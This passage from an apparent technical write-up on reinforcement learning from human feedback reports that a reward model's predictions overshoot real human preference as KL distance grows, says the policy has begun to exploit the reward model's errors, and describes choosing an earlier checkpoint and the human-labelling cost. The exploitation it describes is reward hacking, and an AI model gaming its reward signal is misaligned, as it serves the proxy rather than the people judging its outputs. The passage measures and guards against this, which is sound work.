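| 40 | 2.0 | 81% | 66% |

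The prediction is 5 points too high at 20 nats and 15 points too high at 40, so the policy has begun to exploit other errors. The team chooses the 20-nat checkpoint. On 1,000 fresh prompts, it wins 56% of direct comparisons with the 10-nat checkpoint from the first run, with an uncertainty of 3 points. The whole process took 7,200 human judgements, or 240 hours at two minutes each, including 2,000 judgements to find and retest the earlier checkpoint.
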